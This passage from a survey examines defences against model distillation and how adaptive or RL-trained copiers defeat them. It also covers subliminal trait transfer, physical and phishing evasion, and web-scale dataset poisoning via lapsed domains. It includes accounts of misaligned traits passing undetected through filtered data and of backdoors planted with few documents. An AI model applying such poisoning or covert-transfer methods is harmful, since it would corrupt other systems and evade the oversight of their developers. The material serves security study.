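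Their method, TARS, uses the teacher's attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier text, to choose which sentences to delete. Some parts of this mechanism repeatedly draw on a few sentences, often from much earlier in the trace. TARS ranks sentences by how much later text draws on them. It first deletes those that express doubt, announce a plan or check a result, and it always keeps the problem statement and the final answer. Most of the calculations remain, but the student sees less of how the teacher decided what to do next. The method needs no proxy, and it cannot reduce the teacher's accuracy because editing starts after the teacher has produced its answer.

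TARS makes sense only if students learn to rely on the same sentences as their teachers. Hartman and colleagues compared how a Llama student and its teacher ranked the sentences in 128 traces. On MATH, distillation raised the rank correlation from 0.70 to 0.78. This is only modest support for the idea, because most of the agreement existed before distillation.

Students generally lost more accuracy on MATH and GSM8K as TARS deleted more sentences. On MMLU-Pro, a test that covers many subjects, the deletions did not lower students' accuracy. They also had little effect on the MATH accuracy of a Llama student with 1 billion weights, perhaps because it was already very low.

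The table shows the quality ratings, from 1 to 5, that a language model gave the altered traces. The $\lambda$ values apply to antidistillation sampling.

| Alteration | Teacher on MATH | Trace quality, MATH | Teacher on GSM8K | Trace quality, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 4.62 | 88.9% | 4.89 |
| Sampling, $\lambda=0.08$ | 53.8% | 4.44 | 38.6% | 3.04 |
| Sampling, $\lambda=0.18$ | 40.2% | 2.97 | 11.4% | 1.35 |
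| Up to 5 sentences deleted | 54.7% | 4.34 | 88.9% | 4.68 |
| Up to 15 sentences deleted | 54.7% | 3.32 | 88.9% | 1.73 |
| Up to 30 sentences deleted | 54.7% | 2.56 | 88.9% | 1.06 |

Deleting five sentences is hard to notice by this measure. Deleting fifteen ruins the short traces on GSM8K, so the settings that harm students most are not well hidden. Another measure, perplexity, is higher when a separate language model assigns a text lower probability. On MATH, deletion multiplied perplexity by 1.2 to 2.8, while antidistillation sampling raised it by less than 7%. Screening traces for high perplexity would therefore detect deletion more easily than antidistillation sampling.

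The GSM8K comparison may also be unfair to antidistillation sampling. The teacher's accuracy fell to 38.6% at $\lambda=0.08$. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) used the same teacher and proxy, but accuracy stayed at 70% or more for $\lambda$ up to 0.107. The two groups must have run the method differently.

### Blending the teacher with a weaker model

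Allouah and colleagues describe copying as a game in which the teacher chooses what text to release and the student chooses which of it to learn from. An output's value is how much a student would gain by training on it. If the teacher may move only a limited distance from its normal behaviour, its best response is to multiply each output's probability by $e^{-\lambda\cdot\text{value}}$ and rescale. Measuring value with the proxy's gradients gives antidistillation sampling.

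A cheaper measure of value is how much more probable the teacher finds an output than the proxy does, since such text is likely to contain something that a small model has yet to learn. Taking the difference between the two log-probabilities as the value, and writing $\gamma$ for the weight, gives

$$\tilde p(v)\propto p(v\mid c;\theta_T)^{1-\gamma}\;p(v\mid c;\theta_P)^{\gamma}.$$

Allouah and colleagues call this rule a product of experts and apply it one token at a time. With $\gamma=0.5$, if the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the proxy gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the blend gives them 0.38 and 0.62. The rule needs only one forward pass through each model per token, and no gradients.

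In the GSM8K experiment, $\gamma$ was 0.65, so the proxy influenced each token more than the teacher did, yet the blend solved 82% of the problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6, used as a judge, found clear and checkable steps in more traces from the blend than from antidistillation sampling. On a sample of 30 traces, its ratings agreed fairly well with one human rater's.

### Students that choose what to learn from

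The original test of antidistillation sampling trained the student on every trace exactly as the teacher had written it. That is the distillation equivalent of testing an image defence with an attack that takes no account of it. Allouah and colleagues compared this passive student with an adaptive one, which gives more weight during training to the traces that seem most useful for the task. The quantity that a teacher can use to find harmful text also lets a student find helpful text, with the sign reversed. These are the GSM8K results, averaged over three runs:

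| Teacher | Teacher accuracy | Passive student | Adaptive student | Time to write an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1.00 |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.93 |
| Product of experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.64 |

With antidistillation sampling, the teacher loses 5 points and a passive student loses 23, but the adaptive student loses only about 5. On MATH, both defences limited a passive student to 9% accuracy, compared with 15% when the teacher's answers were unaltered, but the adaptive student reached 13%.

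Under the adaptive test, the product of experts did two points better than antidistillation sampling on GSM8K, a gap too small to rank them given the variation between runs. The product of experts takes much less time to write an answer, however. The adaptive student only reweighted text it already had. A copier who also asked further questions could do better, so these figures are a lower limit on what such a copier would learn.

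Libon and colleagues repeated the GSM8K experiment with the original models, training method and number of questions, but varied what the copier could do. They focused on settings that left the teacher at least 70% accurate. At every such setting, simple cleaning of the collected text alone raised the student's accuracy above its level before distillation. The cleaning required no extra queries and no knowledge of how the defence works. The most striking claim for antidistillation sampling, that training on the traces is worse than not training at all, therefore held only when the copier left obvious damage in the data.

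The outcome also depended on how many queries the copier could make. At the three mildest of five settings, a copier with twice as many queries as questions could train a student almost as good as one taught by an unaltered model. The defence reduced the student's accuracy by about 40% at one assumed number of queries, and by only a few per cent at another. Earlier evaluations had allowed one query per question.

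Libon and colleagues suggest basing the number of queries the copier gets in the test on what honest users would need. If the altered teacher is right 70% of the time and attempts are independent, someone who needs a correct answer has to ask about 1.4 times on average. The real average is higher, because hard questions take many attempts. A stronger alteration causes more wrong answers, so the copier also gets more queries. With this allowance, the student recovered almost completely at the stronger settings. The rule seems sensible, because a provider can hardly stop copiers from asking again while letting frustrated customers do so.

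When the student could also use an optional feature of the interface and make enough queries, it came close to normal accuracy at every setting that kept the teacher's accuracy above 70%. Some providers offer this feature and others have withdrawn it, so a result from one service may not apply to another.

### Reinforcement learning after distillation

Someone who copies a model through distillation can then train the copy further. Developers of reasoning models commonly follow distillation with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes the correct attempts more probable. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether the harm from antidistillation sampling lasts through this further training.

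The main student was Qwen2.5-0.5B, with half a billion weights, and its teacher was a model from the same family three times as large. The experiments used three strengths of alteration: low, which reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10% relative to its normal level, mild, which reduced it by 30%, and high, which reduced it by 86%. Further experiments used the two weaker settings with Llama-3.2-3B as the student and a 7-billion-weight Qwen model as the teacher. Accuracy is averaged over GSM8K and two sets of harder maths problems.

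| Teacher's text | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 40.3% | 12.1% | 24.3% |
| Unaltered | 38.0% | 40.6% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| Low alteration | 34.9% | 40.8% | 17.1% | 22.3% |
| Mild alteration | 30.7% | 41.3% | 14.0% | 21.4% |
| High alteration | 13.1% | 34.3% | – | – |

For the Qwen student, reinforcement learning removed the gap that low and mild alteration had caused. Only the high setting did lasting damage, but it also made the teacher lose 86% of its accuracy, leaving it too inaccurate to be useful. Javaheri and colleagues think a provider would probably not accept even a 10% loss.

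Reinforcement learning without any teacher brought the Qwen student to 40.3% (top row), so the unaltered traces added only 0.3 points in the end. The experiment shows that the altered text did no lasting harm, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a copier could still gain something valuable from that text, because even the original traces barely helped on average. On Minerva, one of the harder sets, the traces did help, and the altered ones helped as much as the originals. Students finished at 39.2% to 39.4%, compared with 36.9% without a teacher.

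The Llama student is a counterexample to the claim in the paper's title. Measured after reinforcement learning, training on the unaltered teacher's answers raised the student's score by 3.6 points, while training on answers with low alteration lowered it by 2 points. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that the student may have had a worse teacher. That could be so, but the provider would still have achieved its aim of making the copy worse. One student recovered and one did not, so it is too early to say that reinforcement learning generally defeats this defence.

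### How far the results reach

The students in all these experiments had between 0.5 and 3 billion weights, but a company that wanted to copy a leading model would train a far larger one. A larger student might be better at ignoring nonsense, or it might learn more of what the owner planted. It is unclear from these experiments which is more likely.

Almost all the tasks are mathematical, which probably helps the copier. A program can check the answer to a maths problem, which makes reinforcement learning straightforward and shows when an altered teacher is wrong. Legal advice and long-form writing can't be checked this way, so alterations to them might be harder to detect and to remove by training. The owner would also find it harder to make sure that the alterations had not misled paying users.

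Javaheri and colleagues report two different accuracies on GSM8K for Llama-3.2-3B before any training, 0.8% in one experiment and 21.1% in another. The prompts may account for the difference. Whether a student has fallen "below the baseline" can therefore depend on how the testers prompted the untrained model.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Altered traces usually contain something a reader could find, such as nonsense words or a missing step. Cloud, Le and colleagues described a case with no visible sign in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They instructed a language model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and trained a fresh copy of the model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% afterwards. Numbers from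 a copy without the instruction did not have this effect.

In another experiment, the teacher was a model that gave harmful answers to ordinary questions because it had been trained on insecure code. Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, from its output. A student trained on the remaining numbers still gave harmful answers almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers.

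The effect generally appeared only if teacher and student had started from the same weights. To see why, let $\theta_0$ be the common starting point, and suppose that acquiring the trait has shifted the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta$. On any input, the teacher's outputs then change by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. A student at $\theta_0$ that takes one small step, of size $\alpha$, to reduce its squared distance from those outputs moves by $\alpha J^{\top}J\Delta$. The dot product of this move with the teacher's shift is

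$$\Delta\cdot\big(\alpha J^{\top}J\Delta\big)=\alpha\,\|J\Delta\|^{2}\;\ge\;0.$$

The student therefore never moves against the teacher's shift, whatever the input's topic, and it moves partly along the shift whenever the teacher's outputs have changed. Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind for a single small step. If the student and teacher start from different weights, their matrices $J$ differ, so the expression is no longer a square and can be positive or negative.

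Suppose the teacher is a tiny network in which one hidden unit feeds two outputs, the word "owl" and the digit 7, both with weight +1. Training the teacher to write "owl" more often strengthens the unit, which also makes 7 slightly more likely. When a student with the same weights learns to write more 7s, the same unit strengthens and "owl" becomes more likely. In a student with a different random start, the unit that feeds 7 might feed "owl" with weight −1, so training on the same numbers would make "owl" less likely.

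Cloud and colleagues found the same dependence in a small classifier of handwritten digits. They gave it three extra outputs that had no meaning and trained a student to match only those outputs on images of random noise. The student then recognised more than half of real digits, although its training had included no digits or labels. Students whose starting weights differed from the classifier's did not learn to do this.

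Inspecting the data can fail because a reader or a filter looks for meaning, while the trait lies in slight shifts in how often certain numbers appear, which affect only a model with matching weights. Cloud and colleagues asked language models to find the trait in the data, but the models could not do so reliably. Testing how the student behaves is more promising, provided the tester thinks of the right question.

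Later work suggests that the effect is real but easily disrupted. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi et al., 2025) traced most of it to a small set of positions where teachers with different traits would have output different tokens. Excluding those positions from the training loss largely stopped the transfer, and rephrasing the prompts was usually enough to suppress it.

Subliminal learning is of little use to a teacher model's owner against competitors, whose students normally start from other weights. It is a greater risk for developers who train one version of their own model on the output of another, because the two versions often start from the same weights.

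## What has been observed in deployed systems

Laboratory experiments show what an attacker could do to a model, but not whether anyone does it outside the laboratory. Evidence about deployed products comes from researchers who test them and from traces left by real attackers. A successful test proves that a product had a weakness, but only the traces can show that someone exploited it. Companies hold most of those traces.

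### Printed patterns and altered objects

An attacker usually cannot edit the images a camera captures and has to change the scene in front of the lens instead. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) reviews 94 such attacks. The targets include systems that recognise traffic signs, people and faces, and the materials include stickers, printed patches, T-shirts, eyeglasses and make-up.

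Working in the physical world costs the attacker control over individual pixels. Suppose a road sign is 200 pixels wide in a picture taken nearby and 40 pixels wide in one taken farther away. Each pixel in the distant picture then averages a block of 25 pixels from the nearby one, so a fine pattern of small increases and decreases largely cancels out. Lighting and viewing angle change the picture further. The attacker therefore looks for a pattern that works on average over many views:

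$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{t}\; L\big(f(t(x+\delta);\theta),\,y\big),$$

where $t$ is a random change of distance, angle or lighting. Athalye and colleagues used the same averaging against defences that alter images at random. A conspicuous sticker also falls outside the small budgets used in most laboratory tests.

Guesmi and colleagues write that adversarial attacks "have manifested in real-world scenarios". Their example, a printed image that still fools a classifier under different lighting, is a researcher's demonstration rather than an attack by a real adversary. A wrong label in such a test also does not show that a car would have an accident, because a car's camera sees a sign many times as the car approaches.

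Physical deception does not depend on deep networks or gradients. Tekeste and colleagues trace it to Matsumoto and colleagues, who showed that fake fingerprints could make recognition systems identify the wrong person.

### Tests on a malware filter and cloud services

Someone who sends a malicious file controls every byte of it, so attacks on malware filters resemble the digital image attacks more closely. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) tests a filter with an attack that uses the gradient to choose which positions in a file to change. Trying more candidate changes at each step helped only up to a point, because the gradient had already picked out the important positions. According to the paper, real attackers could run much the same search without gradients by trying random changes and keeping the best.

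Attacks on cloud services seem to work less well than the research literature suggests. According to *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, recent studies had reported success rates of over 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, a query count similar to the one in the NIST taxonomy. The paper's tests on commercial image-recognition services found the attacks less effective, and it attributes the difference to common mistakes in the earlier evaluations. The low query counts are therefore better evidence about laboratory models than about commercial services.

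### What real phishing pages look like

Phishing pages imitate a well-known company's website to collect passwords. They provide some of the best field evidence on evasion, because criminals produce them in huge numbers and security organisations keep records of them.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and misuse, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then asked a cybersecurity company for data from a phishing detector in use. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages, which human experts had to examine. The vast majority looked unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found evasion techniques that had been known for decades.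 The paper's website has screenshots of 100 evasive pages, so others can check that part of the analysis.

The study's sample contains pages close to the detector's decision boundary, so a page that the detector confidently judged harmless would never have reached the experts. Biggio and Roli argued that a sensible evader aims for this kind of confident mistake. The study is therefore good evidence that simple tricks are common, but weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are rare.

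A much larger collection supports the same conclusion. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) started with 15.7 million phishing addresses reported between July 2021 and July 2023. Their software could open 6.1 million of them. Removing error pages and limiting near-duplicates left 451,514 pages that imitated 270 brands. They ran these pages through seven detectors that compare a page's appearance with that of known brands.

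Most of the detectors did much worse than in their original tests. One, PhishZoo, caught 78.25% of the phishing pages but also had a false positive rate of 93.2%, which makes it useless in practice. These were research models that Ji and colleagues had retrained, so the failures do not count as bypasses of a commercial product. They still matter for products, since some security companies have begun to deploy detectors of this type, according to Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*

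Ji and colleagues examined 6,000 failures by hand. Some pages had no logo or no login form, others showed a logo in a different colour, and one spelled "facebook" in capitals. Other pages had logos that looked legitimate in the detector's internal representation, which could result from deliberate optimisation or from ordinary imitation. The pages alone do not show what their makers intended. For example, a logo may be missing because of carelessness.

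In a separate laboratory test with logos from 110 popular websites, both simple edits and computed perturbations badly weakened logo-based detectors. The perturbations also transferred between detectors. Gradient-based attacks would therefore probably work on such systems, but criminals do not need them if they can evade detection by deleting a logo.

### Why gradient-based attacks might be rare, or merely unseen

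In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector they could not inspect, using as few queries as possible. Apruzzese and colleagues report that the winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and that both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners were the last to submit, and the third-placed team was the first. Query counts don't measure this difference in time, and an attacker who pays for labour might prefer the solution with more queries.

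Research papers rarely consider the money and human effort an attack requires. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks against machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost, and none measured human effort.

The model is also only one part of the system an attacker faces. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as a series of layers. The first layers block attacks that depend on large numbers of attempts, and deep learning is used mainly in the last layer, which few messages reach. The system does not respond immediately, so a spammer cannot easily learn from its responses. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar argument about systems that detect intruders in computer networks. Outsiders cannot see the model's weights and normally cannot query it,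 and the measurements it uses depend on each other, which limits what an attacker can change. The paper also states that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients, but it takes this from Apruzzese and colleagues and did not conduct a new search.

Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)." Their caution is justified, because an attack enters the public record only if someone notices it, works out what happened and publishes the result, and few companies have a reason to publicize a filter's failures. If each gradient-based attack had a 2% chance of entering the record, there would still be a 13% chance that the record contained none after 100 such attacks. An investigator who has the altered file may also be unable to tell whether the attacker used gradients or trial and error.

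The lack of recorded cases is even weaker evidence of how robust the models are, because attackers who succeed with simple tricks have no need to compute perturbations. If developers made those tricks harder, computed perturbations could become worth the effort.

### What practitioners report

Surveys can uncover incidents that companies never publish, although researchers usually cannot verify the answers. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier survey in which practitioners reported both evasion and poisoning. This is consistent with the search of the incident database, since evasion does not have to involve gradients.

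Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI, mainly to find out what outsiders can access. All six types of attack they considered, including evasion, poisoning and model copying, were possible in some of the organisations. But research papers on poisoning often assumed that attackers could alter more of the training data than outsiders could usually access, and papers on copying and black-box evasion often assumed more queries than companies allowed. The participants were volunteers recruited through social media, personal contacts and online AI communities, so their answers cannot be used to estimate rates for the whole industry.

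*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) reports a survey in which 139 practitioners rated their concern about various attacks. Poisoning had the highest average score at 2.37, followed by evasion at 1.99, while model stealing scored 1.71. Individual answers varied far more than these averages, and the gap between evasion and model stealing could easily be due to chance. The scores measure concern, which may follow news coverage more closely than actual risk.

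In a more recent survey, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) questioned only 12 professionals, recruited through a conference for women in cybersecurity and a university's alumni network. Participants with a security education were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, while an education in machine learning made no clear difference. With so few participants, a few different answers could have changed that result. The finding is consistent with two larger interview studies that Kakkad and colleagues cite (one with 28 organisations, the other with 72 participants), which found that many practitioners lacked the skills to secure their models or had little awareness of the threats. Attacks may therefore go unreported because staff are not looking for them.

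### Could someone poison a web-scale dataset?

Most poisoning experiments assume that the poisoner can get altered material into the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) tested that assumption on ten large image datasets. Each is a list of web addresses, usually with captions, and anyone training on it has to download the images. By then some addresses have lapsed, and a new owner could put different images there.

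In 2023, an attacker could have gained control of 0.01% of the pictures in either of two popular collections, LAION-400M and COYO-700M, for \$60. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 pictures. To find out whether anyone still downloaded these collections, Carlini and colleagues bought six lapsed domains that had hosted pictures in each one and recorded the requests, without returning any pictures. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

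They also tested the effect of the poison by altering pictures only in their own copy of the data. They trained a model on LAION-400M with 1,000 altered pictures, or 0.00025% of the total, at addresses that someone could have bought for \$1,000. The model misclassified a chosen image as intended in 60% of attempts. In a second test, the poison made a safety filter wrongly reject a chosen image more than 90% of the time. The poisoner needed only a tiny share of the data, as was the case when 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models.

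Wikipedia is a common source of training text. Its editors usually remove vandalism quickly, but a false edit can survive in one of the site's regular archive copies. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past editing records that a poisoner could get false edits into 6.5% of English articles. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. They made no edits themselves, and they expect that Wikipedia's limits on suspicious accounts would keep a real poisoner well below these figures.

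Carlini and colleagues then looked for signs that someone had already done this. They searched two image collections for domains that had changed hands and now returned different pictures. In the smaller collection they found one such domain, whose new owner was showing advertisements. They found no malicious case in LAION-400M, although they could inspect only a few thousand of the roughly four million domains with changed pictures. The search could not have caught a poisoner who broke into a website or published altered pictures before the list was made, and it does not cover the years since.

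After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six of the datasets added a digital fingerprint for each picture, so downloaders can reject any file that has changed. This check can discard much of a dataset. One collection from 2018 had 3.3 million pictures, of which 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original fingerprints. Many of the mismatches probably had harmless causes, such as resizing. The check also can't detect a picture that was already poisoned when the maintainer recorded its fingerprint.

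Users have misled at least one deployed system by far simpler means. Kakkad and colleagues describe a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter that learned from its conversations. People sent it abusive messages, and within 24 hours it was posting harmful tweets. Users supplied the chatbot's training text directly, so they needed no hidden perturbations or control of a dataset.

### Artists who alter their own pictures

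Artists are among the few people who openly alter data that models might train on. The tool Glaze adds small perturbations to a picture to stop image generators from imitating the artist's style. Another tool, Nightshade, is meant to damage models that train on the pictures it alters.

In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) re-tested popular tools for protecting artists against style imitation. They say the tools have been downloaded millions of times. Simple, readily available methods got around all of them, and human judges confirmed that the imitations succeeded. Hönig and colleagues conclude that the tools give artists a false sense of security.

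Artists are in the same position as the people who used Fawkes and LowKey on their photographs, because whoever trains the model can adapt to the protection after the pictures are published. Download counts reflect how much artists want protection, but they don't measure how many protected pictures have ended up in training data. A test of style imitation doesn't settle whether Nightshade works, because Nightshade aims to damage the model instead.

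### Accusations of large-scale copying

For language models, most of the field evidence comes from companies that say competitors have copied them. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its Claude models for training. Of over 16 million exchanges, it attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

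These are a company's claims about its competitors. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other firms. It also says MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Outsiders cannot check this evidence because the post does not include the underlying records. The post also contains no reply from the accused companies. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter, and it also uses the case to argue for export controls on advanced chips.

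Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) attributed the accusations to Anthropic. Lichtenberg (2026), writing in *Fortune*, placed them in a long debate over what separates fraud from standard industry practice. Anthropic calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method, but objects to the false accounts, the breach of its terms and competitors' use of its models' answers.

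OpenAI made a similar accusation in 2026. According to Libon and colleagues, OpenAI alleges that DeepSeek sent automated queries through intermediaries to avoid detection. They also cite Google's threat-intelligence group, which expressed concern about copying the same year. DeepSeek had faced such accusations in early 2025. Javaheri and colleagues write that those were later rebutted, and their sources include a paper by DeepSeek's own researchers. That rebuttal predates the 2026 accusations, so it does not address them.

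Even if Anthropic's numbers are correct, they do not measure how much the copies improved. A company might discard most of the answers it collects, or gain little from training on them. Anthropic claims that its competitors' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but the post includes no measurement to support this. An independent test would have to compare models trained with and without the collected answers, and only the accused companies could run it.

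### What providers now withhold

Providers have responded by showing users less. Besides withholding token probabilities, some now summarise reasoning traces. According to Libon and colleagues, OpenAI summarises them for its o-series models and Anthropic for Claude 4. Starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic has also stopped letting users write the beginning of the model's answer.

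In the image experiments by Orekondy and colleagues, withholding the target model's probabilities made the copy worse by an amount that depended heavily on the task. There is no comparable measurement for deployed language models, because a provider that withholds probabilities can't observe how good the copy would have been with them.

Replacing full traces with summaries appears to be a weak barrier to training a student model on them. Javaheri and colleagues tested this with an open model whose full traces were available for comparison. After reinforcement learning, a student trained on traces reconstructed from summaries had improved about as much as one trained on the originals. They also report gains from the summaries and answers of Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. The three providers received the results in advance and agreed to their publication. The students were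 again small, so the benefit to a large competitor may differ.

Anthropic's account suggests that copiers look for ways around the restriction. Anthropic says that DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and that Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. If so, summaries may have made copying harder, but they did not stop the attempts.

At least one provider seems to have gone beyond withholding information. Libon and colleagues report that leaked source code from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, contained a feature that silently adds descriptions of nonexistent tools to a session's instructions. They class this as a defence against distillation, since anyone who trains on the recorded sessions would also train on the false descriptions. Anthropic has said publicly only that it is developing safeguards to make its models' outputs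 less useful for illicit copying "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers". That will be hard, because in laboratory tests, altered reasoning traces that harmed student models usually also made the teacher model less accurate or its explanations worse.
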